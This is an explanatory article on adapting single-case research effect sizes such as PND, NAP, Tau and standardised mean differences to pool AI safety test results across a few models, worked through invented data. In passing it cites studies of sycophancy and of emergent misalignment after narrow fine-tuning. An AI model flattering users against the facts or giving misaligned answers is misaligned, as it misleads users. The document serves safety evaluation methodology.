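# Combining Safety Test Results from a Few AI Models: Effect Sizes from Single-Case Research

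## Safety tests on a few models as single-case data

A safety intervention is a change to an AI model, or to its instructions, that is meant to make the model misbehave less often. It may be a sentence in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) or a round of extra training. To find out whether it works, researchers run a model many times without the intervention and many times with it, and compare how often the model misbehaves. Then they do the same with a few more models, commonly two to six.

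Safety tests on a few AI models may produce thousands of observations, but researchers want to generalise about models, and they have only a handful of those. Psychologists and special-education researchers have long worked with similar data. For example, a therapist who treats four children and measures each of them twenty times has 80 measurements but only four children. Researchers in those fields have developed a family of measures for expressing how much each child changed and for combining the results. Safety researchers can compute the same measures for AI models, but it is less clear whether the numbers mean the same thing, and two reasonable measures can rank the same models differently.

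### The usual safety study

Tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the facts, are a typical example. *SWAY* (2026) tests six models: Llama, Mistral, Gemma and three versions of Claude. The basic mitigation adds a short instruction to the start of every prompt, telling the model not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise affect the answer. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

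*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a design with more conditions. The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions without any pressure, then asked again with a user message that pushed back, and finally added four mitigations, one at a time, to the version with pushback. Each mitigation should be compared with the version that has pushback but no mitigation, rather than with the version without pressure. That comparison condition is the baseline, meaning the condition without the safety intervention, whatever else it includes.

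Some interventions change the training instead. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies the broad misbehaviour that can appear after developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers mixed self-reports into the fine-tuning data and averaged scores over three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds.

A trial is one run of a model on one prompt or scenario. A person or another model scores each trial as safe or unsafe (or on a scale), and the share of unsafe trials is the unsafe rate. A single trial is weak evidence, because a model's output varies from run to run. In one evaluation in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers drew 100 answers to each question at temperature 1, a setting that leaves the model's randomness in place. A model has no single unsafe rate, because the rate also depends on the prompts and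 conditions. Certain fine-tuned models in that study gave misaligned answers in 11% of cases without a system prompt and in 3% to 19% of cases with various system prompts, in no clear pattern.

### Single-case experiments

A single-case experiment tests an intervention on one person or one classroom by measuring the same outcome repeatedly, both with and without the intervention. *Single-Case Designs Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010) sets out standards for the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's service for reviewing research on teaching. It describes the case as both the unit that receives the intervention and the unit of analysis, and the case serves as its own comparison. A phase is a series of measurements under one condition. By convention, A stands for a baseline phase and B for an intervention phase.

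Repeated measurement alone doesn't make an experiment. Suppose a smoker counts cigarettes for two weeks, then starts receiving text messages that encourage quitting, and smokes less. Cigarette prices may have gone up that same week, an example that *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* uses to explain why two phases are too few. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (Tate, Perdices and colleagues, 2016) classes this two-phase (A-B) comparison as quasi-experimental because it doesn't control for outside events ("history") or for changes the person would have gone through anyway ("maturation"). To control for these, researchers try to produce the effect several times, at moments they choose.

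In a reversal design, the researcher introduces the intervention, withdraws it and introduces it again (ABAB). If smoking falls whenever the messages start and rises whenever they stop, the price of cigarettes is unlikely to be the explanation. The textbook chapter *Single case designs* describes a simpler ABA study by Armson and Stuart, who measured stuttering in 12 people before, during and after a period in which they heard their own speech at an altered frequency. In the two people whose data the chapter plots, stuttering dropped abruptly when the altered feedback began and later gradually rose again. The design requires an effect that stops when the intervention stops, so it doesn't suit most educational interventions, such as teaching a child to read, because the child keeps the skill after the teaching ends.

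The multiple-baseline design is used for interventions with lasting effects. Several cases, or several skills of one person, begin in baseline together, and the intervention starts at a different time for each. The same chapter describes an adolescent in the youth justice system who was taught two kinds of spelling and vocabulary, one after another. Scores on each skill showed no upward trend until teaching on that skill began. Staggering the start guards against mistaking drift, which is change that would happen anyway, for an effect of the intervention. Chen and Liang (2026) calculate in *Design-based effect sizes and their synthesis in randomized multiple-baseline experiments* that a case improving by 0.1 points per session over 20 sessions, with no help from the intervention, will show an expected difference of 1 point between the phases.

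An alternating-treatments design switches rapidly between conditions, perhaps from one day to the next, in a random or counterbalanced order. Slow changes then affect all the conditions about equally. (Tate and colleagues list a further design, the changing-criterion design, in which the researcher moves a performance target step by step. It has little bearing on safety tests.)

The number of repetitions required is partly a matter of custom. Kratochwill and colleagues ask for three demonstrations of the effect at three points in time, though they concede that the number three has no formal basis. For reversal and multiple-baseline designs, they also want at least five observations per phase, or three if the reviewer attaches reservations. Their document was a pilot, and the What Works Clearinghouse has since issued newer rules, including its *Procedures and Standards Handbook, Version 5.0*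 (2022).

All of this establishes that an intervention worked for one case. *The benefits of single-subject research designs and multi-methodological approaches for neuroscience research* states that a single-subject experiment without replication across individuals has no generality. In *Single-case experimental designs*, Tanious, Manolov and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish randomisation, which protects the validity of the result within the study, from replication, which shows how far the result extends.

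Each case also needs enough data. A change in score from 2 out of 10 to 5 out of 10 may well be luck. *Single case designs* reports simulations that compare a treated set of items with an untreated set, where a person gets each item either right or wrong. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points required about 40 items per set, and a 20-point difference required about 80. With 20 items per set, a 20-point difference was statistically significant only a quarter of the time. Safety trials scored as either safe or unsafe have the same structure, so these figures are a fair first guide for them.

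### Models in place of people

The two kinds of study correspond as follows. The only new term is the batch, a fixed number of trials that the analyst summarizes as one observation.

| Single-case research | Safety test |
|---|---|
| Case: a person or a classroom | Case: one AI model |
| Session | Batch of trials |
| Baseline phase | Batches without the intervention |
| Intervention phase | Batches with the intervention |
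| Outcome, such as outbursts per session | Unsafe responses per batch |
| Replication across people | Replication across models |

The biggest mismatch between single-case studies of people and tests of AI models is that people carry the effects of one session into the next. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) discusses carryover, in which a treatment's effect lingers after the treatment ends, and autocorrelation, in which an observation is correlated with earlier ones. In a sleep-deprivation experiment it describes, two nights of recovery followed each short night so that the effect could wash out before the next round. A model with fixed weights needs no recovery period because the researcher can open a new conversation, which retains nothing from the last trial.

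Researchers have that advantage only if they run each trial in a separate conversation. *MacBehaviour* (2024) presents a software package for behavioural experiments on language models, and one of its designs puts many trials into a single conversation (32 in one validation study). Each question and answer then becomes context for the trials that follow, which makes the model much more like a person in a long testing session.

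A plain A-B comparison is weak in studies of people, but it becomes fairly respectable for a model when every trial starts a fresh conversation, because the model doesn't mature from one day to the next. The test setup can still change. A provider may update the model behind an unchanged name, or the researchers may switch to a different scoring model halfway through. Kratochwill and colleagues list changes in the method of measurement among their threats to validity, under the heading of instrumentation. Researchers can address this with almost no extra work by running trials from both conditions in random order. This makes the study an alternating-treatments design, and any change in the setup then affects both conditions.

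A researcher can also give a model exactly the same prompts in both conditions. This rarely works with people, because they remember the questions, so the closest substitute is a pair of matched lists. *Single case designs* describes a study of word-finding therapy in which Best and colleagues compared 100 trained words with 100 untrained words of similar difficulty in 16 people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Fourteen of the 16 improved significantly on the trained words, and only two did on the untrained ones. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) instead ran the same examples on models under every condition, matched them by identifier and took the difference for each example. This prevents one condition from getting more of the hard prompts by chance. Single-case indices generally don't use such pairs, because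 sessions with people don't come in pairs, so an analyst who relies on those indices alone loses some information.

Batches are more troubling because, unlike therapy sessions, they have no natural length. A hundred trials can make five batches of 20, ten batches of 10 or a single batch of 100. The overall unsafe rate is the same each time, but the rates in small batches vary more around it than the rates in large ones. Any measure that depends on this variation, or on the most extreme batch, therefore depends partly on the choice of batch size, which has nothing to do with the model.

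When an intervention involves training, thousands of trials on one trained copy of a model can measure that copy's behaviour precisely, but they don't show how a second training run on the same data would have turned out. Averaging over several seeds, as in the self-modelling study, addresses this but requires more training runs. Models are also related to each other in ways that four unrelated children aren't. Half of the six models in *SWAY* come from one developer, so agreement among the six is weaker evidence than agreement among six unrelated models would be.

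### Four invented models

The next table shows invented data from a test of one safety instruction on four models. Each model goes through 100 trials without the instruction and 100 with it, in batches of 20, and a researcher counts the unsafe responses in each batch.

| Model | Baseline, unsafe responses per batch | Intervention, unsafe responses per batch | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 10, 16, 12, 13 | 6, 3, 7, 4, 5 | 65% to 25% |
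| B | 2, 4, 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 11% to 4% |
| C | 18, 20, 16, 18, 18 | 14, 15, 12, 13, 16 | 90% to 70% |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% to 0% |

Model A misbehaves often, but its counts can still rise or fall. Model B seldom misbehaves even without the instruction, so its counts are close to the floor of zero. Model C is near the ceiling. In one of its baseline batches all 20 responses were unsafe, so the count could not have shown any worse behavior. Model D never misbehaves, and a count of zero cannot fall, so its data could have shown harm from the instruction but not benefit.

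Models like D appear in real tests. For *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters scored 90 safety cases from each of four models. They found eight failures for DeepSeek, three for Claude, two for Gemini and none for GPT.

### Effect sizes, uncertainty and pooling

An effect size measures how much an intervention changed an outcome, on a scale meant to be comparable across cases or studies. Raw counts are not comparable in this way, because five fewer unsafe responses is a large change out of 20 but a small one out of 2,000. The main types are nonoverlap indices, which depend on how little the intervention observations overlap with the baseline observations in range or rank; standardised mean differences, which express the change in units of spread; and differences, ratios and odds ratios, which compare the baseline and intervention rates.

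Researchers usually express the uncertainty in an estimate as a standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate would typically be from the true value if they repeated the same test many times. For a rate p from n independent trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Model A's baseline rate is 65% over 100 trials, so its standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/100) = 0.048, or about 5 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors either way, here from about 55% to 75%.

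The formula doesn't work for Model D because it gives a standard error of zero, as though 100 trials without a failure had proved that the model could never fail. Exact methods avoid this problem. For the model with no failures in 90 cases, *PresenceBench* gives a 95% interval from 0 to 4.02%, and the same method gives an upper limit of about 3.6% for Model D.

Standard errors of this sort measure only the random variation between trials of a single model. Running more trials can shrink them almost to zero, but the number of models tested is still four.

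Meta-analysis statistically combines effect sizes from several studies or cases, usually as an average that gives more weight to more precise estimates. *Approaches for Estimation and Synthesis of Single-Case Studies*, a guide for education researchers, distinguishes two reasons for doing this. One is to estimate the average effect of a type of intervention, and the other is to learn how effects vary and what the variation depends on. Calculating an effect size for each case suits the second aim, and *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* adds that it can help researchers identify for whom an intervention works best. In safety work, the variation often matters more, because a developer who is about to add an instruction to one model has limited use for the instruction's average effect on four others.

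Estimates will differ by chance from model to model even if the true effect is the same everywhere. Heterogeneity is the variation that remains after allowing for chance. A random-effects meta-analysis accounts for this variation. As *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) explains, the pooled number is then the mean of a distribution of true effects instead of a single effect that all cases share.

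The effects of safety interventions seem to vary a lot between models. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), three models received the same instruction to speak protectively. Llama used more protective vocabulary. Qwen's use of it barely changed, at 0.99 times baseline in Japanese and 1.17 times in English. GPT-4o-mini's use of it in Japanese fell to 0.74 times baseline, the opposite of the intended effect.

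Some apparent heterogeneity comes from the scale, though. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how unpleasant their situation was, from 1 to 7, before and after using a tool that was described as bringing relief but changed nothing in the task. The standardised effect ranged from 0.39 for GPT-5.1 to 2.96 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1's average rating started at 2.08, against 4.00 to 4.66 for the others, and the researchers attribute its small effect to the scale's floor. That's plausible, but the ratings alone can't show whether GPT-5.1 responds weakly or just had little room to drop. The same problem applies to Model B.

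No published synthesis of AI safety results appears to use the single-case indices by name, so computing them for AI models means borrowing a method from another field. Syntheses in neighbouring areas mostly use methods from group research. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses Hedges' g, a standardised mean difference with a correction for small samples. The closest in layout is *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), an analysis of AI agents that write software. Its researchers treated each of 126 agent configurations as one "study" and pooled the effects under a random-effects model. They dropped a configuration from an analysis whenever its effect was undefined, for example because the behaviour never varied within it. Model D, the only model that was safe from the start, would drop out in the same way under some measures, and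 the average would then cover only the other three.

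## Nonoverlap indices

Researchers who run single-case experiments have traditionally judged the results by eye, plotting the observations in order and checking whether the intervention points overlap with the baseline points. A nonoverlap index quantifies this separation. It depends only on which observations are better, not on how much better they are, so comparing a batch with 7 unsafe responses to one with 8 gives the same result as comparing it to one with 18. This makes the indices easy to compute on almost any data, but it also causes most of their problems.

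*Effect size in single-case research* (Parker, Vannest and Davis, 2011) compared nine nonoverlap indices. Each has one version for outcomes that should rise and another for outcomes that should fall. Unsafe responses should fall, so "better" means "lower" for the four invented models.

### Percentage of nonoverlapping data

The oldest index is the percentage of nonoverlapping data, or PND, which Scruggs, Mastropieri and Casto proposed in 1987. The analyst finds the best baseline observation and counts how many intervention observations beat it. For an outcome that should fall:

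PND = 100% × (intervention observations below the lowest baseline observation) / n

Here n is the number of intervention observations. An observation that merely equals the best baseline observation doesn't count.

Model A's best baseline batch had 10 unsafe responses, and all five intervention batches had 7 or fewer, so its PND is 100%. Model B's best baseline batch had 1, and only the two intervention batches with 0 had fewer, so its PND is 40%. Model C's best baseline batch had 16, and four of the five intervention batches had fewer, so its PND is 80%. Model D's baseline batches all had 0 unsafe responses, so no intervention batch could have fewer, and its PND is 0%.

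For decades PND was the standard choice. In *Review of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses of Single-Subject Experimental Studies*, Jamshidi, Heyvaert and Van den Noortgate examined 178 meta-analyses and reviews from 1985 to 2015. Of the 161 that used effect sizes, 99 (61%) used PND, 26 the improvement rate difference, 15 PAND, 11 NAP and 10 Tau-U. PND became less common late in the period, falling from 44 of the 53 reviews with effect sizes in 2006 to 2010 to 36 of the 82 in 2011 to 2015.

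This popularity is awkward because PND depends on the length of the baseline. Suppose an intervention has no effect and no two observations are tied. Take the m baseline observations and any one intervention observation. All m + 1 come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the lowest, and the chance that the intervention observation is the lowest is 1/(m + 1). PND averages this over the intervention observations, so its expected value is also 1/(m + 1).

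An instruction that has no effect gets an average PND of 17% with 5 baseline batches and 5% with 20. Pustejovsky (2015), in *Procedural sensitivities of the non-overlap effect sizes for single-case designs*, simulated behavioural data with 5 to 20 baseline sessions and found that the formula behind these averages was exact when there were no ties. Ties lower the average, because a tie doesn't count as an improvement.

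The problem remains even when the intervention works. An extra baseline observation can only lower the best baseline value or leave it unchanged. So for a given set of intervention results, collecting more baseline data can reduce the PND but never increase it. This property is perverse in any field, but it's worse for AI models than for children, because a researcher can easily run another twenty baseline batches.

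PND also depends on a single baseline observation. Suppose the researcher had run a sixth baseline batch on Model A and, by chance, only 3 responses had been unsafe. None of the five intervention batches is below 3, so Model A's PND would fall from 100% to 0%, even though its unsafe rate would still have dropped sharply.

Finally, nobody has worked out the sampling distribution of PND, so it has no standard error, and a meta-analyst can't weight PND values by their precision. Of the 99 reviews using PND that Jamshidi and colleagues examined, 76 took a simple average of the values and 7 took a weighted average. In 2019, the developers of SingleCaseES, an R package for computing these indices, added a warning that appears whenever a user calculates PND.

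### PAND and the improvement rate difference

The percentage of all nonoverlapping data, or PAND, uses every observation instead of relying on one extreme baseline value. The analyst removes the fewest observations, from either condition, needed to eliminate overlap between the two conditions. PAND is the percentage that remains. For Model B, the analyst must remove three of the ten observations (for example, the two baseline batches with 1 and the intervention batch with 2), so PAND is 70%. The developers of PAND suggested that an intervention with no effect would score 50%, but the average score is higher because choosing the most favourable removals exploits chance differences between the conditions. *Supplementary materials for "Procedural sensitivities of effect sizes for single-case designs"* (Pustejovsky, 2017) reports simulations in which the average PAND with no effect ranged from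 59% to 81%, depending on the number of observations in each phase.

The improvement rate difference (IRD) uses the same removals. It is the share of intervention observations that count as improved minus the share of baseline observations that do. With the removals above, four of Model B's five intervention batches and two of its five baseline batches count as improved, so the IRD is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. When both conditions have the same number of observations, IRD equals 2 × PAND − 1. When they don't, the value depends on which observations the analyst removes, and Manolov, Solanas and colleagues note in *Choosing among techniques for quantifying single-case intervention effectiveness* that there is no single way to choose them. IRD's developers recommend splitting the removals evenly. IRD also has the same problem with phase length as PAND. When there was no effect, its average in Pustejovsky's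 simulations ranged from 0.17 to 0.41.

### Nonoverlap of all pairs, and Tau

Nonoverlap of all pairs, or NAP, compares every baseline observation with every intervention observation. With m baseline and n intervention observations there are m × n pairs. The analyst counts the pairs in which the intervention observation is better (P), the pairs in which it is worse (N) and the ties (T), and then computes:

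NAP = (P + ½T) / (m × n)

A value of 1 means that the intervention observation is better in every comparison. A value of 0 means that it is worse in every comparison, which indicates harm. PND can't distinguish harm from an absence of benefit. If the intervention has no effect, the expected value is 0.50, regardless of the number of observations.

Model B has 25 pairs. The two intervention batches with 0 unsafe responses each have fewer than all five baseline batches (2, 4, 1, 3 and 1), which gives 10 wins. The two batches with 1 each win against three baseline batches and tie with two, which adds 6 wins and 4 ties. The batch with 2 adds 2 wins, 1 tie and 2 losses. The total is 18 wins, 5 ties and 2 losses, so NAP = (18 + 2.5)/25 = 0.82.

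Tau uses the same counts but subtracts losses from wins:

Tau = (P − N) / (m × n)

For Model B, this is (18 − 2)/25 = 0.64. Tau runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no effect. It contains the same information as NAP, because Tau = 2 × NAP − 1. To see this, note that P + N + T = m × n, so doubling NAP and subtracting 1 gives (2P + T − P − N − T)/(m × n), which is (P − N)/(m × n). Analysts can therefore use whichever scale they prefer.

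| Model | Unsafe rate | PND | PAND | IRD | NAP | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% to 25% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 11% to 4% | 40% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| C | 90% to 70% | 80% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| D | 0% to 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

All 25 of Model D's pairs are ties, which gives a NAP of 0.50, the highest possible for a model whose baseline counts are all zero. A NAP of 0.50 is usually read as "no effect", which is literally true here because the instruction changed nothing. But a reader who sees 0.50 in a column of results will probably conclude that the instruction failed on Model D, when there was nothing for it to fix.

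NAP is much steadier than PND. With the fluke baseline batch of 3 unsafe responses, Model A's NAP would go from 1.00 to 0.85, while its PND collapsed to 0%. Real data show the same thing. DiCarlo, Reid and Stricklin measured how often three young children with disabilities played with toys without prompting, before and after the children could choose among toys they preferred. Here higher is better. Pustejovsky's supplement gives the data and the indices:

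| Child | Average share of intervals with toy play | PND | NAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 8.5% to 14.8% | 0 | 75.4 |
| Vai | 48.9% to 51.3% | 0 | 51.4 |
| Sam | 41.5% to 78.8% | 50 | 93.5 |

Amy's PND of 0 comes from one baseline session in which she played in 40% of the intervals. She played in 20% of the intervals in her next-best baseline session and 27.5% in her best intervention session. Without the 40% session, her PND would be 30 and her NAP 82 (the supplement puts NAP on a scale of 0 to 100). Amy's play rose by about three quarters and Vai's barely changed. NAP distinguishes the two, but PND gives them the same score.

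### The same statistic under other names

NAP is the probability that a randomly chosen intervention observation is better than a randomly chosen baseline observation, with ties counting half. Statisticians in several fields beyond special education have arrived at the same quantity, which psychologists call the probability of superiority. Ruscio and Gera (2013) trace it to McGraw and Wong, who introduced a "common language" effect size in 1992 and calculated it by assuming normal distributions with equal variances. Others then dropped those assumptions and gave the result various names.

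One of those names is the A statistic, from *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics* (Vargha and Delaney, 2000). *Effect size definitions and mathematical details* (Pustejovsky, Swan and Chen, 2026) states that NAP is exactly equivalent to it. NAP is also the Mann-Whitney U statistic divided by the number of pairs. The Mann-Whitney test is a standard rank test for comparing two groups.

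The area under the ROC curve, which machine-learning researchers use to evaluate classifiers, is the same number. Suppose a classifier receives only a batch's count of unsafe responses and labels the batch "baseline" if the count is above some threshold and "intervention" otherwise. The ROC curve plots, for every threshold, the share of baseline batches labelled correctly against the share of intervention batches labelled wrongly. The area under the curve is the probability that a random baseline batch has a higher count than a random intervention batch, with ties counting half. For Model B the area is 0.82.

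Machine-learning researchers also use NAP to compare methods, but under a different name. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, researchers often have only a few training runs per task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) recommends several statistics for this situation, including the "probability of improvement". This is the probability that a run of method X scores higher than a run of method Y on the same task, averaged over tasks. The probability for a single task is a NAP, with the runs of Y as the baseline.

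Agarwal and colleagues compared pairs of methods on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 tasks, using 10 runs per task. Researchers had claimed that one method in each pair was better than the other. For a number of these claims, the supposedly better method had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the other, and in one case the chance was 40% to 50%. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that a method that improves every task by 1% can get the same score on this measure as one that improves every task by 100%.

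Tau equals the risk difference, but only for single trials scored safe or unsafe. Let p be the baseline unsafe rate and q the unsafe rate under the intervention. A pair of trials favours the intervention when the baseline trial is unsafe and the intervention trial is safe, which happens in a share p(1 − q) of pairs. The reverse happens in a share q(1 − p). Tau is the first share minus the second, which simplifies to p − q. For Model A, Tau is 0.40 on single trials but 1.00 on batches of 20, so it depends heavily on batch size.

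### The ceiling

NAP reaches its maximum of 1.00 once the worst intervention observation is better than the best baseline observation. Model A's lowest baseline count is 10. Its NAP would be 1.00 whether all five of its intervention batches had a count of 9, for an unsafe rate of 45%, or a count of 0, a difference that would matter a lot to a developer.

*Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* shows the problem in a study by Knochel and colleagues, who trained school staff to praise students for specific behaviour. On the graph, one pair of participants clearly improved more than the others. Every pair still had a NAP of 100, because no observation after the training overlapped with any before it. According to the guide, an index that gives nearly all participants the top score is of little help in finding out which of them benefit most.

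NAP can be nearly the same for effects of different sizes, even below its maximum of 1. Model C's NAP of 0.98 is practically the same as Model A's, but its unsafe rate fell by 20 percentage points, while Model A's fell by 40. Model C still misbehaves in 70% of trials. Its NAP is high because its batches vary little compared with the drop, so the counts from before and after barely overlap.

### Standard error and independence

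Unlike PND, NAP has a standard error, and in fact it has several. The simplest holds when the intervention has no effect:

SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n))

With five batches in each condition this is 0.19. Pustejovsky and colleagues note that it tends to be too large when there is an effect. A formula that they credit to Hanley and McNeil uses the data themselves:

SE = √((NAP(1 − NAP) + (n − 1)Q₁ + (m − 1)Q₂) / (m × n))

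For each baseline observation, the analyst calculates the share of intervention observations that are better than it. Q₁ is the average squared difference between these shares and NAP. Q₂ is calculated the same way, using the share of baseline observations that each intervention observation improves on. For Model B, Q₁ and Q₂ are both 0.0336, and the standard error is 0.13.

The usual interval of two standard errors either way would run from 0.56 to 1.08 for Model B, but a probability can't exceed 1. Newcombe's method, which Pustejovsky and colleagues recommend in their software documentation, keeps the interval within bounds. It gives roughly 0.45 to 0.96 for Model B and 0.64 to 1.00 for Model A. Unlike the usual interval, Newcombe's interval for Model B includes 0.50, so a NAP of 0.82 from ten batches is compatible with an instruction that does nothing.

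When every comparison favours the intervention, all the terms in the data-based formula are zero, and so is the standard error. The standard error of an unsafe rate has much the same problem when there are no failures. The SingleCaseES package avoids a zero standard error by replacing a NAP of 1 with a slightly lower value, which is 0.98 for Model A. The resulting standard error is about 0.04, less than a third of Model B's. It is small more because of the ceiling than because the estimate is precise, which matters when a meta-analysis weights cases by their standard errors.

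All the formulas assume that the observations are independent of each other and, within each condition, come from the same distribution. Data from people are often autocorrelated, which violates the first assumption. Manolov and colleagues simulated short autocorrelated series, 100,000 times per condition, and found that the average value of NAP changed little. It also changed little when the observations varied more in one phase than in the other, except when the data were strongly skewed. The value of IRD was distorted in both situations. The standard error of NAP could still be wrong even when its average value is correct.

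When every trial of an AI model starts a fresh conversation, prompts are more likely to cause problems than autocorrelation is. If one batch contains harder prompts than another, the batches don't come from the same distribution. And if the researcher uses the same 20 prompts for the first batch of each condition, the results of those two batches will tend to be high or low together. The formulas don't account for this, so they will usually overstate the uncertainty. Assigning prompts to batches at random solves the first problem but not the second.

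### Correcting for trend

NAP and Tau don't account for the order of observations, which can be a serious omission. *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* gives the example of Denny, a participant in a study of writing instruction. His NAP was 80, with a 95% confidence interval of 56 to 92, but his scores were already climbing during the baseline phase, so some or all of the apparent improvement may have been drift. Manolov and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a steady trend inflates NAP.

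Tau-U was an attempt to fix this. The analyst counts the pairs within the baseline phase in which the later observation is better, subtracts the pairs in which it is worse, and calls the result S. Then:

Tau-U = (P − N − S) / (m × n)

Model B's baseline counts were 2, 4, 1, 3 and 1, in that order. The later batch is better in six of the ten pairs, worse in three and tied in one, so S is 6 − 3 = 3. Tau-U is (18 − 2 − 3)/25 = 0.52, compared with a Tau of 0.64.

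Tarlow (2017), in *An Improved Rank Correlation Effect Size Statistic for Single-Case Designs*, objected that Tau-U can go beyond −1 and 1, that its values are inflated, that an analyst can't draw the correction on a graph, and that the correction is too weak, so ineffective treatments too often appear effective. For example, if Model A's baseline counts had come in the order 10, 12, 13, 14, 16, the model would have been getting steadily worse. All ten pairs would then count against improvement, S would be −10, and Tau-U would be (25 + 10)/25 = 1.40, above the limit of 1. In the opposite order, the same counts would give 0.60.

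The size of the correction also depends on the lengths of the phases. The blog post *Tau-U* works through a model in which the outcome follows a steady trend and the intervention has no effect. With one fairly steep trend, the expected value of Tau-U ranged from −0.8 to 0.3 depending only on the number of observations in each phase. In a multiple-baseline design, the baselines intentionally differ in length, so the cases' Tau-U values aren't on the same scale.

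The name Tau-U also refers to two different indices. According to the follow-up post *What is Tau-U*, the developers originally divided by the number of pairs between the phases plus the number of pairs within the baseline, but in later articles they divided by the number of pairs between the phases alone. Model B's value is 13/35 = 0.37 with the original version and 0.52 with the later one. A paper that reports "Tau-U = 0.52" is hard to interpret unless it gives a formula or names a program.

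Tarlow's replacement, baseline-corrected Tau, removes the trend first. The analyst calculates the slope between every pair of baseline observations and takes the median, which a single odd observation can't shift very far. The analyst then extends this trend through the intervention phase, subtracts it from all the data, and computes Tau on what remains. The correction can be drawn on a graph, and the result shows whether the observations improved beyond where the trend was already taking them.

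Tarlow proposed correcting for baseline trend only if the trend is statistically significant. A longer baseline is more likely to produce a significant trend, so the result still depends on phase length. He also used a version of Tau with an adjustment for ties that shrinks the scale. Model A, which has no significant baseline trend and complete nonoverlap, would score 0.75 instead of 1.00 under his procedure. *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* recommends correcting in every case and computing Tau directly, which avoids both problems. The standard errors are still only approximate because they leave out the uncertainty in the slope, which is large with five baseline observations.

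Most safety tests don't need trend correction. If a researcher runs the trials of both conditions in random order, the order of the batches is arbitrary and Model B's slight downward drift is noise. Correcting for it replaces a Tau of 0.64 with a less reliable number. Trend correction is worth considering when all the baseline trials were run first, over a period in which the test setup might have changed, though even then improving the test design would be more convincing.

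### The case for nonoverlap indices

Despite these defects, people still use the indices, partly because they assume so little. NAP doesn't require a normal distribution or equal variances, and counts of unsafe responses near zero have neither. The analyst doesn't need to estimate a standard deviation from five batches or divide by a baseline rate that may be zero. NAP can be calculated even for Model D, although that value needs a footnote.

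NAP also works on any ordered scale. Suppose a grader sorts responses into refusals, partial help with a harmful request, and full help. Averaging these as 0, 1 and 2 assumes that the step from refusal to partial help is as large as the step from partial to full help. NAP uses only the order of the grades, so it would be the same if they were numbered 0, 1 and 50. The same applies to the 1-to-7 ratings of discomfort in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, where a fall from 5 to 4 may not equal a fall from 3 to 2.

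The better argument for the indices is that they suit the question of whether there was any effect at all. *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* says that telling large effects from very large ones may not be critical if the purpose of a synthesis is to confirm an effect or rule one out. In the 1980s, the developers of PND similarly described it as a measure of an effect's "convincingness". Pustejovsky's 2015 manuscript, though critical of the indices, takes a compatible view. In his simulations they behaved in some respects like test statistics, which grow with both the size of an effect and the precision of the measurements, and he suggests reading them as strength of evidence that the effect isn't zero. He rejects them as measures of effect size. The published version, *Procedural sensitivities of effect sizes for single-case designs with behavioral outcome measures* (Pustejovsky,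 2019), again calls their sensitivity to study procedures a significant limitation for meta-analysis.

This seems right for safety tests too, at least for NAP. PND seems to have little use, since NAP needs the same data and takes only a few more seconds. Model C's 0.98 is good evidence that the instruction changed the model's behaviour. But a developer deciding whether to release Model C would need to know that it still gives an unsafe response 70% of the time, which no nonoverlap index shows.

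## Standardised mean differences within and between models

A standardised mean difference (SMD) reflects the size of the change, unlike a nonoverlap index. The analyst divides the difference between the baseline and intervention means by a standard deviation, which measures how much observations typically vary. The result has no units, so in principle the analyst can compare a change in counts of unsafe responses with a change on a 1-to-7 rating scale.

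The size of a standardised mean difference depends heavily on which standard deviation the analyst divides by. A model's batches vary around that model's own average, and models also differ from each other, often by far more. The invented instruction has an average effect of about 2.5 when the denominator is the spread among each model's own batches, but only about 0.4 when the denominator also includes the differences between models.

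### The within-case SMD

The within-case SMD divides the mean change in one case by the standard deviation of that case's own observations:

within-case SMD = (baseline mean − intervention mean) / s

With the subtraction in this order, a positive value means fewer unsafe responses. Model A's baseline counts were 14, 10, 16, 12 and 13, with a mean of 13. The squared deviations add up to 20. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of batches) gives a variance of 5, so the standard deviation is √5 = 2.24. The intervention mean is 5, so Model A's SMD is (13 − 5)/√5 = 3.58.

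| Model | Mean unsafe responses per batch | Baseline standard deviation | SMD with baseline standard deviation | SMD with pooled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.0 to 5.0 | 2.24 | 3.58 | 4.13 |
| B | 2.2 to 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.28 |
| C | 18.0 to 14.0 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| D | 0 to 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The SMD can keep increasing after nonoverlap is complete. If the instruction had eliminated Model A's unsafe responses, the model's SMD would have been 13/2.24 = 5.81, while its NAP would have stayed at 1.00.

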